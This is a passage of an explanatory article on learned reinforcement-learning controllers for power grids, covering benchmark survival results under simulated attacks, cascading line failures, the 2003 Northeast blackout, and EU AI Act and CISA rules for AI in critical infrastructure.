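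This is good news for tasks where failure is an obvious physical event. But people had designed all six rewards to keep a grid running, and none was flawed in the way that average speed was in the merging task. Survival time is also an incomplete measure. Marchesini and colleagues mention an unresolved debate about how often operators can switch a component without wearing it out, and a policy that wore out switches would score just as well on survival time.

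The results in the second column are less reassuring, ranging from 45% to 74%. Training with attacks was difficult, and at least one policy still seemed to be improving when training stopped, so some of the spread may come from incomplete learning. The results support the narrower conclusion that the reward mattered little when the policy learned the task well and the simulation already penalised the main failure.

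### Failures that spread faster than people can act

The same policies did far worse when the opponent was active in the test. PPO trained without attacks survived 87% of time steps on the undisturbed grid and less than 5% on the attacked one. Training with attacks raised survival on the attacked grid only to about 6%. A non-learning program that simulated every available action one step ahead and chose the best fell from 100% to 9%. So most of the drop came from the difficulty of the attacked grid rather than from a lack of training on attacks.

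The difficulty comes partly from physics, because when a power line disconnects, its power moves to the remaining lines. Suppose three identical lines share 240 megawatts and each can carry 100. If one fails, the other two must carry 120 each, and their protection will disconnect them too. If the three had shared only 180 megawatts, the remaining two would carry 90 each and stay connected.

Grid operators plan for the loss of any single component, a rule they call *N-1 security*. The largest grids in the RL2Grid benchmark have 186 lines, so a program can check the failure of each line in a given grid state with 186 simulations. But there are 17,205 possible pairs of line failures and more than a million sets of three, and almost none of these would occur during a trial of a few months.

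Disconnecting an overloaded line is a safeguard. Van der Sar and colleagues explain that an overloaded line can sag dangerously close to the ground or permanently damage equipment, so losing the line temporarily is usually better. But each disconnection puts more load on the other lines, which can help a blackout spread.

A blackout hit the northeastern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003. According to the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), a software fault had disabled the alarms in an Ohio utility's control room without the operators realising it. The regional coordinator's state estimator, which calculates the condition of the grid from meter readings, was also out of action for much of the afternoon. Three major lines disconnected after touching overgrown trees, although none was carrying more than its emergency limit.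 Shortly after four o'clock another important line failed, and within about seven minutes the collapse had spread across an area with 50 million people. Estimates of the cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The blackout illustrates how ordinary safeguards can fail together, but it is not evidence about how often learned controllers fail, because machine learning played no part. The limits on the lines were set on the assumption that the trees had been trimmed, and the people who could have stepped in did not know that they needed to. By the last few minutes, human override was of little use. A controller like BCOOLER, which acts every five minutes, would have had one or two chances to respond.

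A grid failure is more expensive than one caused by the warmed thermometer in a family home because many people depend on the same grid and the failure spreads quickly. Fewer people depend on a cooling plant, and its failures spread more slowly, which is probably one reason companies were willing to try learned control there first.

### Legal treatment

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure as "high-risk", because its failure could endanger people's lives and health. Software that sorts job applications is in the same class. The Act puts harmful manipulation and deception by AI in a stricter class, and has banned them since February 2025.

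The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include risk management and human oversight, do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. For stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

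Most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machines, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the change. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery regulation.

Not every AI system in a power company is high-risk under the European Union regulation. Classification depends heavily on what counts as a "safety component", a crucial notion according to the regulation's preamble. A program that disconnects overloaded lines would presumably qualify, but a load forecaster might not, even if operators rely on it to schedule power plants. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission issued draft guidelines on classification at about the time the final text appeared.

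Security agencies have also published advice on AI in *operational technology*, the computers that run physical equipment. The American agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several partners published the main document, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, in December 2025. This non-binding document recommends human oversight and ways for a system to fail safely, and advises against letting large language models make safety decisions.
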